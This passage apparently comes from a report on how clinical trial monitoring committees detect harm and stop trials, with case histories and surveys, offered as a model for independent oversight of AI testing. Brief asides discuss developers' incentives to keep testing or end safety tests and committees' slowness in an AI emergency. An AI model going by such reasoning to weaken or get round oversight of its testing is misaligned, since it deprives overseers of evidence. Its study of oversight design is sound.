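A looser boundary produces more false alarms. According to the FDA's draft guidance, stronger proof of harm may be appropriate when a drug seems to be working, because the committee may need a precise estimate of a side effect to judge whether the benefit outweighs it.

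### The Women's Health Initiative

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, ran a trial whose monitoring plan used several of these ideas. The trial assigned 8,506 women aged 50 to 79 to daily tablets of oestrogen plus progestin, a hormone treatment for women past the menopause, and 8,102 to placebo. Doctors already prescribed these hormones widely. Studies comparing users with non-users had suggested that hormones cut heart disease by 40 to 50%, so heart disease was the main outcome. Breast cancer was the main feared harm.

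*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the plan was developed. The trial's statisticians wrote several sets of imaginary results as they might look with about two-thirds of the data in. For each set, committee members said whether they would stop the trial, continue it or be unable to decide. The statisticians then designed boundaries to match the members' judgment.

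The plan set O'Brien-Fleming boundaries for 15 half-yearly interim analyses. It allowed a 5% error rate for harm but only 2.5% for benefit, because the volunteers were mostly healthy women with less to gain than patients would. Breast cancer had its own 5% error rate. Seven other possible harms shared another 5%, so each had a much stricter boundary.

The committee would consider stopping for harm only if a single disease crossed its boundary and a global index had a z-score below −1.0. The plan included the index because hormones might prevent broken hips but cause cancer. The index recorded the first event each woman had from a list of heart disease, stroke, a blood clot in the lung, breast, bowel or womb cancer, hip fracture, and death from any other cause. The statisticians defined it in advance, so nobody could pick the diseases that made hormones look good or bad.

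The plan's designers expected hormones to take years to work, so their test gave little weight to early events. Events got full weight only after three years for heart disease and ten for cancer. This weighting partly hid the early signs of harm to the heart and blood vessels. After another trial reported a similar pattern in 1998, the committee asked for unweighted figures as well. By early 2000 the unweighted z-scores for heart disease, stroke and lung clots had passed −1.96, but none had crossed its boundary. The committee kept the trial going and had the women told about the risks, then repeated the warning in 2001.

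By May 2001, according to SISCER, the committee was convinced that hormones would not prevent heart disease. But it did not stop the trial for futility, because only an unmistakable result was likely to change what doctors prescribed.

In early April 2002, the statisticians analysed the data collected up to the end of February:

| Outcome | Women on hormones | Women on placebo | Weighted z-score | Boundary for harm |
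|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 160 | 116 | −3.19 | −2.32 |
| Heart disease | 160 | 119 | −1.23 | −3.25 |
| Stroke | 120 | 80 | −2.33 | −3.25 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 66 | 31 | −2.17 | −3.25 |
| Hip fracture | 42 | 61 | 1.89 | −3.25 |
| Bowel cancer | 41 | 63 | 2.73 | −3.25 |
| Global index | 713 | 592 | −1.62 | −1.00 |

The breast cancer result had crossed its boundary and the index supported a finding of harm, but the committee's next meeting was about eight weeks away. The statisticians told the official allowed to see unblinded data at the sponsor, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, and ran an unscheduled analysis with two more months of results. The z-score weakened to −2.92 but was still past the boundary. On 31 May the committee recommended stopping the trial, about three years early, and the institute's director, who attended, accepted. The extra analysis made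 a fluke less likely, but thousands of women kept taking hormones for almost two months after the boundary was crossed.

The excess risk to each woman was small. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported eight more breast cancers, eight more strokes, eight more lung clots and seven more cases of heart disease a year for every 10,000 women on hormones. It also reported six fewer bowel cancers and five fewer hip fractures. The committee weighed all these outcomes, not just breast cancer.

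Some critics reasonably doubted the breast cancer result. Without the weighting, its z-score in the February data was −2.05, which would not have crossed the boundary. The weighting, which the designers had chosen years earlier, made harm to the heart harder to detect and harm from cancer easier. Later evidence supports the committee. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports that with long-term follow-up, breast cancer was 28% more common among women assigned to the combined hormones, with a margin of error that clearly excludes zero.

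### Monitoring without a schedule

The boundaries above are valid only if the trial has a planned end and the results don't influence when the committee looks at the data. Anytime-valid methods remove both conditions. Many of them use e-values, which measure evidence as the winnings from a series of bets against the claim that a drug does nothing.

In the invented trial, a statistician could start with a stake of 1 and bet on each death as it occurred. If the drug does nothing and the groups stay about the same size, the next death is equally likely to come from either group. The statistician might multiply the stake by 1.12 after each death on placebo and by 0.88 after each death on the drug. These two numbers average 1, so the bet is fair and the expected stake stays at 1 however long the betting continues. If the drug saves lives, more of the deaths will be on placebo and the stake will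 tend to grow.

Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in the 1930s, limits the chance that winnings from a fair bet ever reach a given level. If the drug does nothing, the bet is fair, and the chance that a stake of 1 ever grows to 1/α is at most α. For a 5% error rate, the threshold is therefore 1/0.05, or 20. To see why the limit holds, suppose a gambler quits on reaching 20, which happens with probability p. The gambler's expected winnings are then at least 20 × p. A fair bet with a stake of 1 can't have expected winnings above 1, so p can't exceed 1/20.

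The committee can check the data after every death, or extend the trial because the results are nearly convincing, without pushing the error rate above its limit. The statistician can even change the bet, as long as each bet is set before the outcome it concerns.

This flexibility makes it harder to declare success, so a trial that uses e-values will usually need more patients than one with a fixed schedule. In the invented trial, the winnings would be 10.0 at the second look (1.12 multiplied by itself 88 times, times 0.88 multiplied by itself 60 times) and 7.6 at the end. No fixed pair of fair multipliers would have reached 20 at any of the five looks, although all three of the older rules would have declared success.

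### Why a boundary is only a guide

A boundary controls the error rate only if the committee has a known comparison, such as a placebo group, that shows what luck alone would produce. A test of an AI model may have nothing equivalent. The designers must also have chosen the outcome before seeing any results. During the hormone trial, a proposal to change the list of monitored diseases failed because the trial's own data had prompted it, so the change would have raised the risk of a false alarm.

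Even when the assumptions hold, a boundary usually concerns one outcome, while the committee must weigh all outcomes, the quality of the data and any news from other trials. The FDA's draft therefore allows committees to request analyses outside the statistical plan. Anderson and colleagues write that the hormone trial's committee used its plan as a starting point and was not bound by it.

The same committee monitored a trial of oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. By late 2003, 144 women on oestrogen had had strokes, compared with 106 on placebo. The z-score was −2.54, short of the boundary of −2.79, and the global index was close to neutral. The committee could not agree on whether to continue. The institute asked a separate group to review the results and stopped the trial in February 2004, although no boundary had been crossed. The extra strokes endangered healthy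 women, and the trial was unlikely to show in its remaining time that oestrogen protected the heart.

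## Case histories from trials: warnings that worked and warnings that failed

Most published accounts of monitoring committees at work come from people who took part. *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, 2006) collects 29 of them. The editors mostly picked trials that they or their colleagues knew, many in cardiology, and asked participants to describe each one as they had experienced it. Failures tend to become public in other ways, such as when patients sue, journalists obtain documents or regulators investigate.

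These cases are not a random sample, so they can show how a warning succeeds or fails, but not how often. For each trial, it helps to ask what the evidence was, who saw it and when, whom they told, and what those people did about it.

### CAST: drugs that corrected the heartbeat and raised deaths

After a heart attack, people who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Flecainide and similar drugs suppress extra beats, so in the 1980s many American doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent these deaths. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes an early trial of a similar drug, unpublished throughout the 1980s, in which nine people died on the drug and one on placebo.

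The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Patients first tried up to three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. If a drug suppressed their extra beats, they entered the main trial, where half took that drug and half took a placebo. This design favoured the drugs because it excluded anyone who reacted badly at the start.

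The designers had planned to test only for benefit. Before seeing any results, the monitoring committee added a boundary for harm.

In September 1988 the committee reviewed the trial's first 22 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests. Nineteen were in one group and three in the other, which gives a z-score of about 3.4 for groups of equal size. The statistician had labelled the groups X and Y, and the members chose not to learn which was which. Because several hundred such events were expected in the trial, they thought 22 were too few to act on, regardless of which group had the 19.

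By the following spring the gap had widened. The committee learned that most of the deaths were among patients on the drugs, and in mid-April 1989 it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The institute agreed within days and had the investigators take patients off both drugs. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial had followed 755 patients on the drugs and 743 on placebo for an average of ten months. In the final count, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo.

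The warning in CAST worked because it reached people who could act on it, and they acted quickly. Still, about seven months passed between the first striking result and the decision. If the members had known in September that the 19 events were among patients taking the drugs, they might have called an extra meeting sooner. Like the FDA, Paul Canner, who wrote the Coronary Drug Project chapter in the casebook edited by DeMets and colleagues, opposed hiding the groups' identities from a committee. He pointed out that members already have to absorb hundreds of pages of tables in a short time, and may miss a pattern if they don't know which group is which.

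The institute continued to test moricizine in a second trial, CAST II, which also ended early. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment.

People still disagree about the lesson of CAST. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the result for people who have had a heart attack but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to other heart conditions. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* contrasts the usual account, in which trial statistics refuted a plausible biological theory, with one that stresses the drug manufacturers' financial interests. Both accounts fit the facts, a common problem when drawing lessons from a single case.

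### ILLUMINATE: a decision within a day

Pfizer hoped that torcetrapib would prevent heart attacks by raising HDL, or "good," cholesterol. Its main trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people with heart disease or diabetes between August 2004 and December 2005. All took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* reports a planned follow-up of about four and a half years.

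Judged by blood tests, torcetrapib worked very well. *Unravelling HDL* reports that HDL cholesterol rose by 72% and LDL, the harmful kind, fell by nearly 25%. But the monitoring committee could also see that, by the end of November 2006, 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 on atorvastatin alone. This difference had crossed the trial's boundary, which required a probability below 1% that chance would produce such a gap.

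The committee gave Pfizer its advice on Saturday 2 December, and Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug that day. Two days earlier, its chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, had told investors that torcetrapib was one of the most important compounds of its generation. The timing suggests that the results had stayed confidential and that Pfizer's leaders learned of the deaths from the committee.

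The later results supported the decision. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports that torcetrapib raised the share of patients who had a cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, by 1.2 percentage points and the share who died by 0.4 points.

Pfizer acted impressively fast, but its decision was easier than most. The evidence was a count of deaths, the comparison group differed only in not taking torcetrapib, and both sides had agreed on the boundary beforehand. Pfizer also had little to gain from continuing, since regulators would almost certainly not have approved a heart drug that killed more people than it saved. An AI developer may have much more to gain, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking skills.

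*Beyond Body Weight* attributes the deaths to side effects unrelated to cholesterol, including higher blood pressure and a rise in aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The proteomics study found that a score based on nine proteins in stored blood samples indicated harm after three months of treatment. But that study came more than a decade later, when its researchers already knew the trial's outcome, so the committee in 2006 had to rely on deaths to detect the harm.

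### VIGOR: an ambiguous comparison and a compromised committee

Merck began selling rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller, as Vioxx in 1999. Its main attraction was that it seemed less likely than older painkillers to cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. To test this, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR from January 1999 to March 2000. The trial assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller, and had no placebo group.

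Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems. But by the end of 1999 the monitoring committee had seen serious heart problems or deaths in 79 patients on Vioxx, compared with 41 on naproxen. With about 4,000 patients in each group, that difference gives a z-score of about 3.5. The trial had no plan for analysing heart problems, so it had no statistical boundary for them.

The five members met for the last time that December and let the trial continue. In a statement to National Public Radio (NPR), which investigated the trial in 2006, the committee said it could not tell whether Vioxx was causing harm, naproxen was preventing it, or both. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a blog post that quotes the NPR report at length, also says several outside experts thought the rising number of heart problems should have ended the trial.

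The committee had some grounds for uncertainty. Naproxen makes blood clot less easily, as aspirin does, and aspirin prevents heart attacks. Without a placebo group, the committee could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. However, the complete results showed 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented four out of five heart attacks, which is much more than aspirin does. An FDA reviewer pointed out that no placebo-controlled trial supported the theory that naproxen protected the heart. She also concluded that naproxen would be the better choice for the heart whatever the explanation (Berman, 2021, *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*).

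That second point seems to me the stronger one for a safety committee.

Whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks than they would have had on naproxen. The committee still had to weigh this against their lower rate of stomach bleeds, which can also be fatal.

The Vioxx trial's monitoring committee asked Merck to analyse the heart problems as soon as possible. According to NPR, Merck wanted to wait. When the committee's chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted, Merck proposed counting only the heart problems reported up to a month before the trial ended, and he agreed. The cutoff for stomach problems was later. Three of the 20 heart attacks on Vioxx fell between the two cutoffs and never appeared in the published paper.

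Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, gave a different account in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said that the committee had set the cut-off date, that the two dates were about two weeks apart, and that investigators outside Merck learned of the three extra heart attacks only six months after publication. He argued that researchers must not change such rules afterwards, and that the extra cases raised the relative risk only from four to five. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, replied that a paper on a drug's safety must present all the relevant data on risk.

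Schnitzer was right that three more heart attacks made little difference to the estimate. But the paper also played down the heart attacks it did include. Berman points out that it compared Vioxx with naproxen for stomach problems, then reversed the comparison for heart attacks, so readers saw a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen instead of a fivefold risk for Vioxx.

The committee's independence was also in doubt. NPR reported that:

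- Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair;
- soon after accepting the cut-off date, while some patients were still taking the drugs, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day;
- another member, David Bjorkman, gave talks for Merck in the summer of 1999;
- a Merck employee attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes.

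Weinblatt replied that he had used his independent medical judgment, "uninfluenced by any other considerations or interests", and that the committee had finished its work before he took the contract. Bjorkman first told NPR that he had not given talks for Merck in that period, then said he had forgotten the talks and found them in his records. A lawyer for Merck said that the employee's presence had not stifled discussion.

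Merck denied acting improperly, and Heinley (2006), writing for the company in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, said its marketing had given a balanced account of benefits and risks. In September 2006 Merck released a report that its board had commissioned from a former judge, John Martin, whose 20-month investigation found that senior managers had acted with integrity. A securities lawyer not involved in the litigation said in the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* that such a conclusion from the company's own counsel was no surprise. Some of Merck's critics had interests too. Krumholz, Hines and colleagues (2007) disclosed in *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* that they had studied the court documents at the request of people suing the company.

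Because of Weinblatt's ties to Merck, no one can be confident that he would have given the same answer without them. Conflict-of-interest rules exist to prevent that doubt. The ties don't prove that money changed anyone's vote, and the comparison was ambiguous enough that an independent committee might also have let the trial continue.

A trial with a placebo group settled the question more than four years later. It was testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon, and its monitoring committee recommended stopping because of a significant increase in heart problems. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004 (Nissen, *ADAPT*, 2006). NPR's *Q&A* (2006) contrasts the prompt end of that trial with the decision to continue VIGOR.

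Psaty and Kronmal (2008) reanalysed two other Merck trials of Vioxx, in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. One of the trials had no monitoring board to receive a warning. By April 2001, Merck's own analysis of the two trials had found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on placebo. Psaty and Kronmal, who had both worked as consultants for plaintiffs, concluded that the company did not give this analysis to the FDA or the public promptly.

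### Early signs that would have misled

Early signs can prove wrong, so VIGOR does not justify stopping every trial at the first bad one. In the Coronary Drug Project, clofibrate, one of five treatments, appeared to be saving lives. Three times in the first 30 months, its z-score passed 1.96, the threshold for significance in a single test. The committee continued the trial. By the end, 25.5% of men on clofibrate had died, compared with 25.4% on placebo.

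The same committee voted unanimously to stop dextrothyroxine in higher-risk men, who were clearly doing badly on it. Lower-risk men had at first seemed to do better on the drug than on placebo, but that advantage disappeared over the next few months. The motion to stop the drug for them as well passed by seven votes to six. Another competent committee could easily have reached a different decision from the same figures.

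Stopping a trial hastily can also leave its results inconclusive. The Alzheimer's Disease Anti-Inflammatory Prevention Trial (ADAPT) was comparing naproxen and celecoxib, a drug related to Vioxx, with placebo. On 17 December 2004 Pfizer announced that another trial had linked celecoxib to heart problems, and ADAPT's leaders then suspended both drugs. Nissen called this "the wrong way to stop a clinical trial" and argued that nobody could reliably interpret the data. ADAPT's figures suggested that naproxen raised the risk of heart problems, which would undermine Merck's explanation of VIGOR, but they are too weak to settle the question.

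ADAPT's leaders faced a dilemma, since their participants were healthy volunteers who had just heard alarming news about one of the drugs, celecoxib. Even so, the leaders could have suspended that drug alone.

### LIGHT: confidential results in a patent

Contrave is a weight-loss pill that combines naltrexone and bupropion. Because it can raise blood pressure and pulse, the FDA wanted evidence that it did not greatly increase the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Its manufacturer, Orexigen, therefore began a trial called LIGHT, which assigned 8,910 people to Contrave or placebo. *Extended-release naltrexone/bupropion is safe and effective among subjects with type 2 diabetes* describes the participants as overweight or obese people with heart disease, or with diabetes and at least two other risk factors.

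Orexigen could seek FDA approval for Contrave before the trial ended if an interim analysis ruled out a doubling of risk. The analysis would take place after a quarter of the expected heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The monitoring committee and a limited group at Orexigen could see the results for this purpose, while everyone else was meant to stay blinded until the trial finished. The analysis met the FDA's requirement, and the agency approved Contrave in September 2014. By then, more than 100 people had seen the figures. The FDA concluded that this had compromised the trial and required Orexigen to run a new one.

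In March 2015 the figures became public in a patent, which claimed that Contrave could reduce cardiovascular events. Orexigen also filed them with the US securities regulator, and its share price jumped. The company said it had to make sure that all investors received the results because the patent had made them public.

The results looked excellent, but the next quarter of the data reversed them. *Pharmacologic Treatment of Obesity in adults and its impact on comorbidities*, a Brazilian treatment guideline, gives the totals at each analysis, from which one can work out what happened in between:

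| Stage of the trial | Patients with an event on Contrave | Patients with an event on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% of expected events | 35 | 59 |
| Next 25% | 55 | 43 |
| Total at 50% | 90 | 102 |

The z-score was about 2.5 at the first analysis, but an O'Brien-Fleming type of boundary would have required about 4.3 so early in the trial. By the second analysis the z-score had fallen to about 0.9. The trial had never shown that Contrave protected the heart, although anyone who read the patent could have thought it had.

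The academic doctors leading the trial recommended ending it because they feared that participants and doctors who believed the early figures would no longer accept a placebo or report symptoms impartially. Orexigen agreed. In May 2015 the Cleveland Clinic, which coordinated the trial, published the less favourable results.

Shareholders sued Orexigen, alleging that it had promoted the first results and then stayed silent about the second. In 2018, a federal appeals court revived part of their case, ruling that the allegations were plausible enough to proceed without deciding whether they were true.

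LIGHT was vulnerable because its sponsor had a legitimate reason to see interim results and a financial reason to publish them. The committee's judgment was not at fault. An AI developer often has both reasons, since its staff need test results to do their work and a striking result can attract customers and investors.

### AstraZeneca: a committee that objected in public

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in its American trial. BioSpace's *U.S. Officials* reports that the figure came from 32,449 participants, of whom 141 had fallen ill with COVID-19. The monitoring committee had seen more recent data and thought the announcement was misleading.

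Late that day the committee wrote to AstraZeneca and to two government agencies: the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which was helping run the trial, and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which was helping fund it. In the letter, the committee put the vaccine's efficacy at 69% to 74%, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021).

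NIAID made the dispute public in what WKAR's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Data Questioned By Safety Board* (2021) called "an unusual post-midnight statement". The statement, as quoted in Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*, cautiously said that the company "may have" included outdated information, which may have given an incomplete view. ContagionLive reported that the committee had accused AstraZeneca of deliberately misleading the public, but the outlet was paraphrasing a letter it knew through *The New York Times*.

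AstraZeneca replied within hours. The company said its figure came from a planned interim analysis of data up to 17 February, and that a preliminary look at the fuller results agreed with it (HCPLive, *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim*, 2021). Two days later it announced an efficacy of 76%, based on 190 cases. The final published paper reported 74%.

Both sides could therefore claim some support. The final figure was barely within the committee's range, but it was also close to 79%. A trial with 141 cases can't measure efficacy precisely. If twice as many people received the vaccine as the placebo, as the trial planned, a rough calculation gives an uncertainty range of about 70% to 85%. AstraZeneca had also followed its analysis plan, but it chose to announce a month-old figure without telling the public that less favourable data were available.

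The public received a correction within three days, much faster than in VIGOR. The main reason was probably that the committee did not have to rely on the company to pass on its objection. It could also tell the government agency that had set it up and was involved in the trial. But the correction also made a safe and effective vaccine look suspect when many people were already nervous about vaccination.

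### CONVINCE: a sponsor that stopped for commercial reasons

A monitoring committee has little power over a sponsor that no longer wants the trial's result. The CONVINCE trial compared a slow-release form of verapamil, a drug for high blood pressure, with two older and cheaper drugs. The drug company Searle began the trial in 1996 and enrolled 16,602 people in 15 countries. It planned to follow them for about five years, until 2,024 had had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease.

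Searle became part of Pharmacia in 2000, and at the end of that year Pharmacia closed the trial two years early, citing commercial reasons. The monitoring committee had not found harm, overwhelming benefit or futility, and the company made its decision without seeing the unblinded results.

By then 364 people on verapamil and 365 on the older drugs had suffered one of the main outcomes, about a third of the planned total. The results were almost identical in the two groups, but there were too few events to establish that the treatments were equally good. Patients had accepted the risks and inconvenience of a trial that could no longer answer its question. An editorial in *JAMA*, which published the results, called the closure "a broken pact with researchers and patients".

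CONVINCE exposes a gap in the usual arrangement, under which a committee can advise a sponsor to stop a trial but cannot make it continue one. Pharmacia had the right to close the trial and did not hide its reasons, and a company can't be expected to fund research forever. But the same gap could matter for AI if a developer ended the safety tests its committee relied on, because the committee would then have no evidence with which to object.

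### TGN1412 and fialuridine: when stopping comes too late

On 13 March 2006, six healthy male volunteers in a London hospital became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells. TeGenero, a small German company, had developed the drug to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases, and the research contractor Parexel ran the trial.

Staff gave the drug to six men, one after another, about ten minutes apart. Two other volunteers received a placebo. Each man on the drug fell ill between 50 and 90 minutes after his infusion, first with headache, back pain and fever, then with failing lungs and kidneys. All six had received the drug before staff understood how serious the reaction was. They all survived after intensive care, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

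Waiting two hours after the first man's infusion would probably have helped, because the staff would have seen his reaction before treating the second man. A monitoring committee meeting later could not have helped. A British government expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended such gaps between participants in future first human trials of risky new drugs, and European regulators adopted similar advice in 2007.

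The group also criticised the usual method of choosing a first dose. TeGenero had started with one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, but the group estimated that this amount would still occupy about 90% of the drug's targets on human T cells. Researchers later found that some of the monkeys' T cells lack the molecule the drug binds to, so the animal tests could not have revealed the danger.

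TeGenero said it had followed the rules and that nobody could have predicted the reaction from its tests. Britain's medicines regulator, which had approved the trial, largely agreed. Its inspectors found some shortcomings in the paperwork but no error in the drug's manufacture or dosing that would explain the reaction.

The harm from fialuridine took months to appear. In the spring of 1993, doctors at the National Institutes of Health began giving this antiviral drug to 15 people with chronic hepatitis B, in a trial sponsored by Eli Lilly. They planned six months of treatment. The amount of virus in the patients' blood fell quickly, and for weeks the drug appeared to be a success.

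In the 13th week, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The doctors stopped the trial at once and told the other patients to stop taking the drug, but fialuridine had damaged the mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy, and the damage continued after treatment ended. Seven patients became severely ill. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants.

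Reviewers later disagreed about whether there had been an earlier warning. Other patients had taken fialuridine for two or four weeks in previous studies, and some had died months afterwards. Their doctors had blamed hepatitis, AIDS or other illnesses. An FDA task force concluded in 1993 that several of these cases, taken together, had pointed to the drug. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reviewed the same studies in 1995 and found that the researchers had acted properly and could not reasonably have foreseen the deaths.

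Part of the difficulty was that those studies had no adequate control group. Hepatitis B can itself cause liver failure, so each death could be attributed to the disease, and without similar untreated patients for comparison, the doctors could not tell that there were too many deaths. The studies were also short, and the doctors who ran them had little reason to keep looking for side effects months after the last dose.

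## Surveys and systematic reviews: how committees perform across many trials

Most clinical trials have no monitoring committee, although committees are common in large or dangerous ones. Grant, Altman and colleagues searched leading medical journals by hand for randomised trials published in 2000, and reported the results in *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (2005), part of the British DAMOCLES project. A committee was reported in 60% of trials with at least 1,000 participants, compared with 6% of those with fewer than 100. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a US public-private partnership, included a similar search for 2010 in its *Data Monitoring Committees Project Expert Meeting* (2015).

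A trial can have a committee that its published papers don't mention, so registers are probably a better guide to which trials have one. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, has a field for researchers to state whether their trial has a committee.

| Trials counted | Number | Share reporting a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Published in selected journals, 2000 | 662 | 18% |
| Published in selected journals, 2010 | 816 | 39% |
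| Registered, mid- and late-stage, company sponsor, 2007–2013 | 8,823 | 25% |
| Registered, mid- and late-stage, other sponsor, 2007–2013 | 5,377 | 50% |
| Registered, children only, 2008–2021 | 13,928 | 40% |

The last row comes from *Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Machado, Mainoli and colleagues, 2023), which found no clear trend over the 14 years. In 11% of the records, the question about a committee was left blank. Among late-stage, double-blind trials at several centres, which matter most to regulators, 59% had a committee. Neither the FDA nor *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on writing trial plans, calls for a committee in every trial, so a low overall figure isn't necessarily a failure.

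Companies use committees much less than public sponsors do. *Characteristics of Clinical Trials Registered in ClinicalTrials.gov, 2007-2010* (2012) found that the odds of having a committee were about one-ninth as high for company trials as for NIH trials, after adjusting for other differences between trials. At that ratio, if half of a set of NIH trials had a committee, about 10% of comparable company trials would. Companies told CTTI that they often have internal safety groups separate from the team running the trial, but these groups, like an AI developer's own evaluators, are not independent.

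### What committee members report

In late 2014 CTTI surveyed 76 committee members, 52 trial organisers and 15 staff of the centres that prepare committees' reports. It also held focus groups with 42 people. Anyone who received the survey could forward it, so nobody knows how many people ignored it or how typical the respondents were.

Members reported that they could work independently and had not felt pressure to reach a particular decision. They said any pressure came from fellow members. These reports are reassuring but weak evidence, because people whose judgment has been compromised may not notice or admit it. The chair of the VIGOR committee also insisted he had been impartial. In CTTI's survey, 74% of members said a sponsor had approached them about joining a committee.

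Only 6 of 72 committee members had had formal training for the role. According to CTTI, one of the few courses available was run online by a US government institute, took about an hour, and was completed by 16 people in 2014. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials*, based on interviews with 22 members in Africa, the Americas, South Asia and Britain, found that just one had specific training. Many of the others had learned on the job, and many thought recruitment was somewhat exclusive.

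Committees may also be too slow. In the focus group for regulators and ethics boards, one view was that they don't meet quickly enough to catch serious safety problems. Contracts may not help, since 67% of organisers said contracts typically covered pay for unscheduled meetings, but only 46% of members agreed. These problems would matter more for AI, because a committee handling surprises would do much of its work at short notice.

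Less is known about the rules committees work under. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 charters with criteria the DAMOCLES group had published 20 years earlier, and found that the charters broadly met them. But the sample included only charters the researchers could obtain, and sponsors with poor charters may be less willing to share them. In *Survey of professional views on sharing interim results*, only half of 207 respondents had ever worked on a trial whose charter specified which interim results the committee could share and with whom. Unclear rules about sharing could lead to leaks like the one that ruined LIGHT.

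Practice was even looser in about 2002, when Grant and colleagues surveyed ongoing trials, mostly British and publicly funded. Of 20 trials with a committee, only one had a formal conflict-of-interest policy. One drug company had staffed a committee with its own employees, though none of them worked on the trial.

### How often sponsors reject advice

Committee members in CTTI's survey said sponsors almost always accepted their recommendations. However, most recommendations are probably to continue the trial as planned, which sponsors are usually glad to hear. None of these surveys reports how often sponsors reject recommendations to stop or change a trial, which would be a more useful figure.

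Outsiders would struggle to count such rejections. At CTTI's 2015 meeting, some participants worried that regulators would never learn that a sponsor had ignored its committee. Yet participants agreed that a committee should get the sponsor's permission before contacting the FDA. Ethics boards are more likely to find out, because sponsors typically have to send them the committee's letters. Members of the regulators' focus group said a board would ask a sponsor to justify rejecting advice.

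Grant and colleagues describe one sponsor that overruled its committee to stop a trial. When the American hormone trial ended in July 2002, Britain's Medical Research Council was funding a similar one. The British trial's monitoring and steering committees both recommended continuing because they thought the American results left too much uncertain. The council eventually stopped the trial, after spending millions of pounds to set it up. A sponsor's power to reject advice can therefore lead to more caution as well as less.

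Grant and colleagues examined the policies of 20 funders, regulators and other bodies. Eighteen treated a committee's report as advice, and two treated it as binding.

### What research on groups suggests

Very few researchers have watched monitoring committees make decisions, so the DAMOCLES team looked at research on other small groups. The 57 reviews it examined covered juries, political advisers and many laboratory experiments, often with students, so the lessons for trial committees are indirect.

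Discussion is known to change how much risk people will accept. In a meta-analysis of 14 articles, larger groups, groups of strangers and groups of experts tended to become more willing to take risks, while small groups whose members knew each other tended to become more cautious. A monitoring committee is usually small and expert, so it is hard to say whether discussion would make it more or less cautious.

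The wording of a choice can also affect which option people prefer. In one experiment, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would certainly save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was preferred by 72%. When the experimenters described the same options in terms of deaths, most people preferred the gamble. Grant and colleagues concluded that a committee's report should give full information on both the benefits and the harms of every treatment.

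They also drew some practical advice from the research:

- The chair should be experienced and impartial, because a chair who pushes an opinion can steer the decision.
- Early votes should be secret, since an early show of hands encourages people to join the majority. Open votes work better after a full discussion.
- When the evidence is very uncertain, it can help to ask one member to argue against the emerging view.
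- A group of six to 12 people is probably best.

In the trials published in 2000 that gave a number, the median committee had four members. Most of the ongoing trials that described how their committees made decisions relied on consensus, and only two used votes. Jury research suggests that requiring unanimity makes a group deliberate longer and more carefully, but also makes deadlock more likely. In an AI emergency, a deadlocked committee might let work continue by default.

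### The dispute over trials that stop early for benefit

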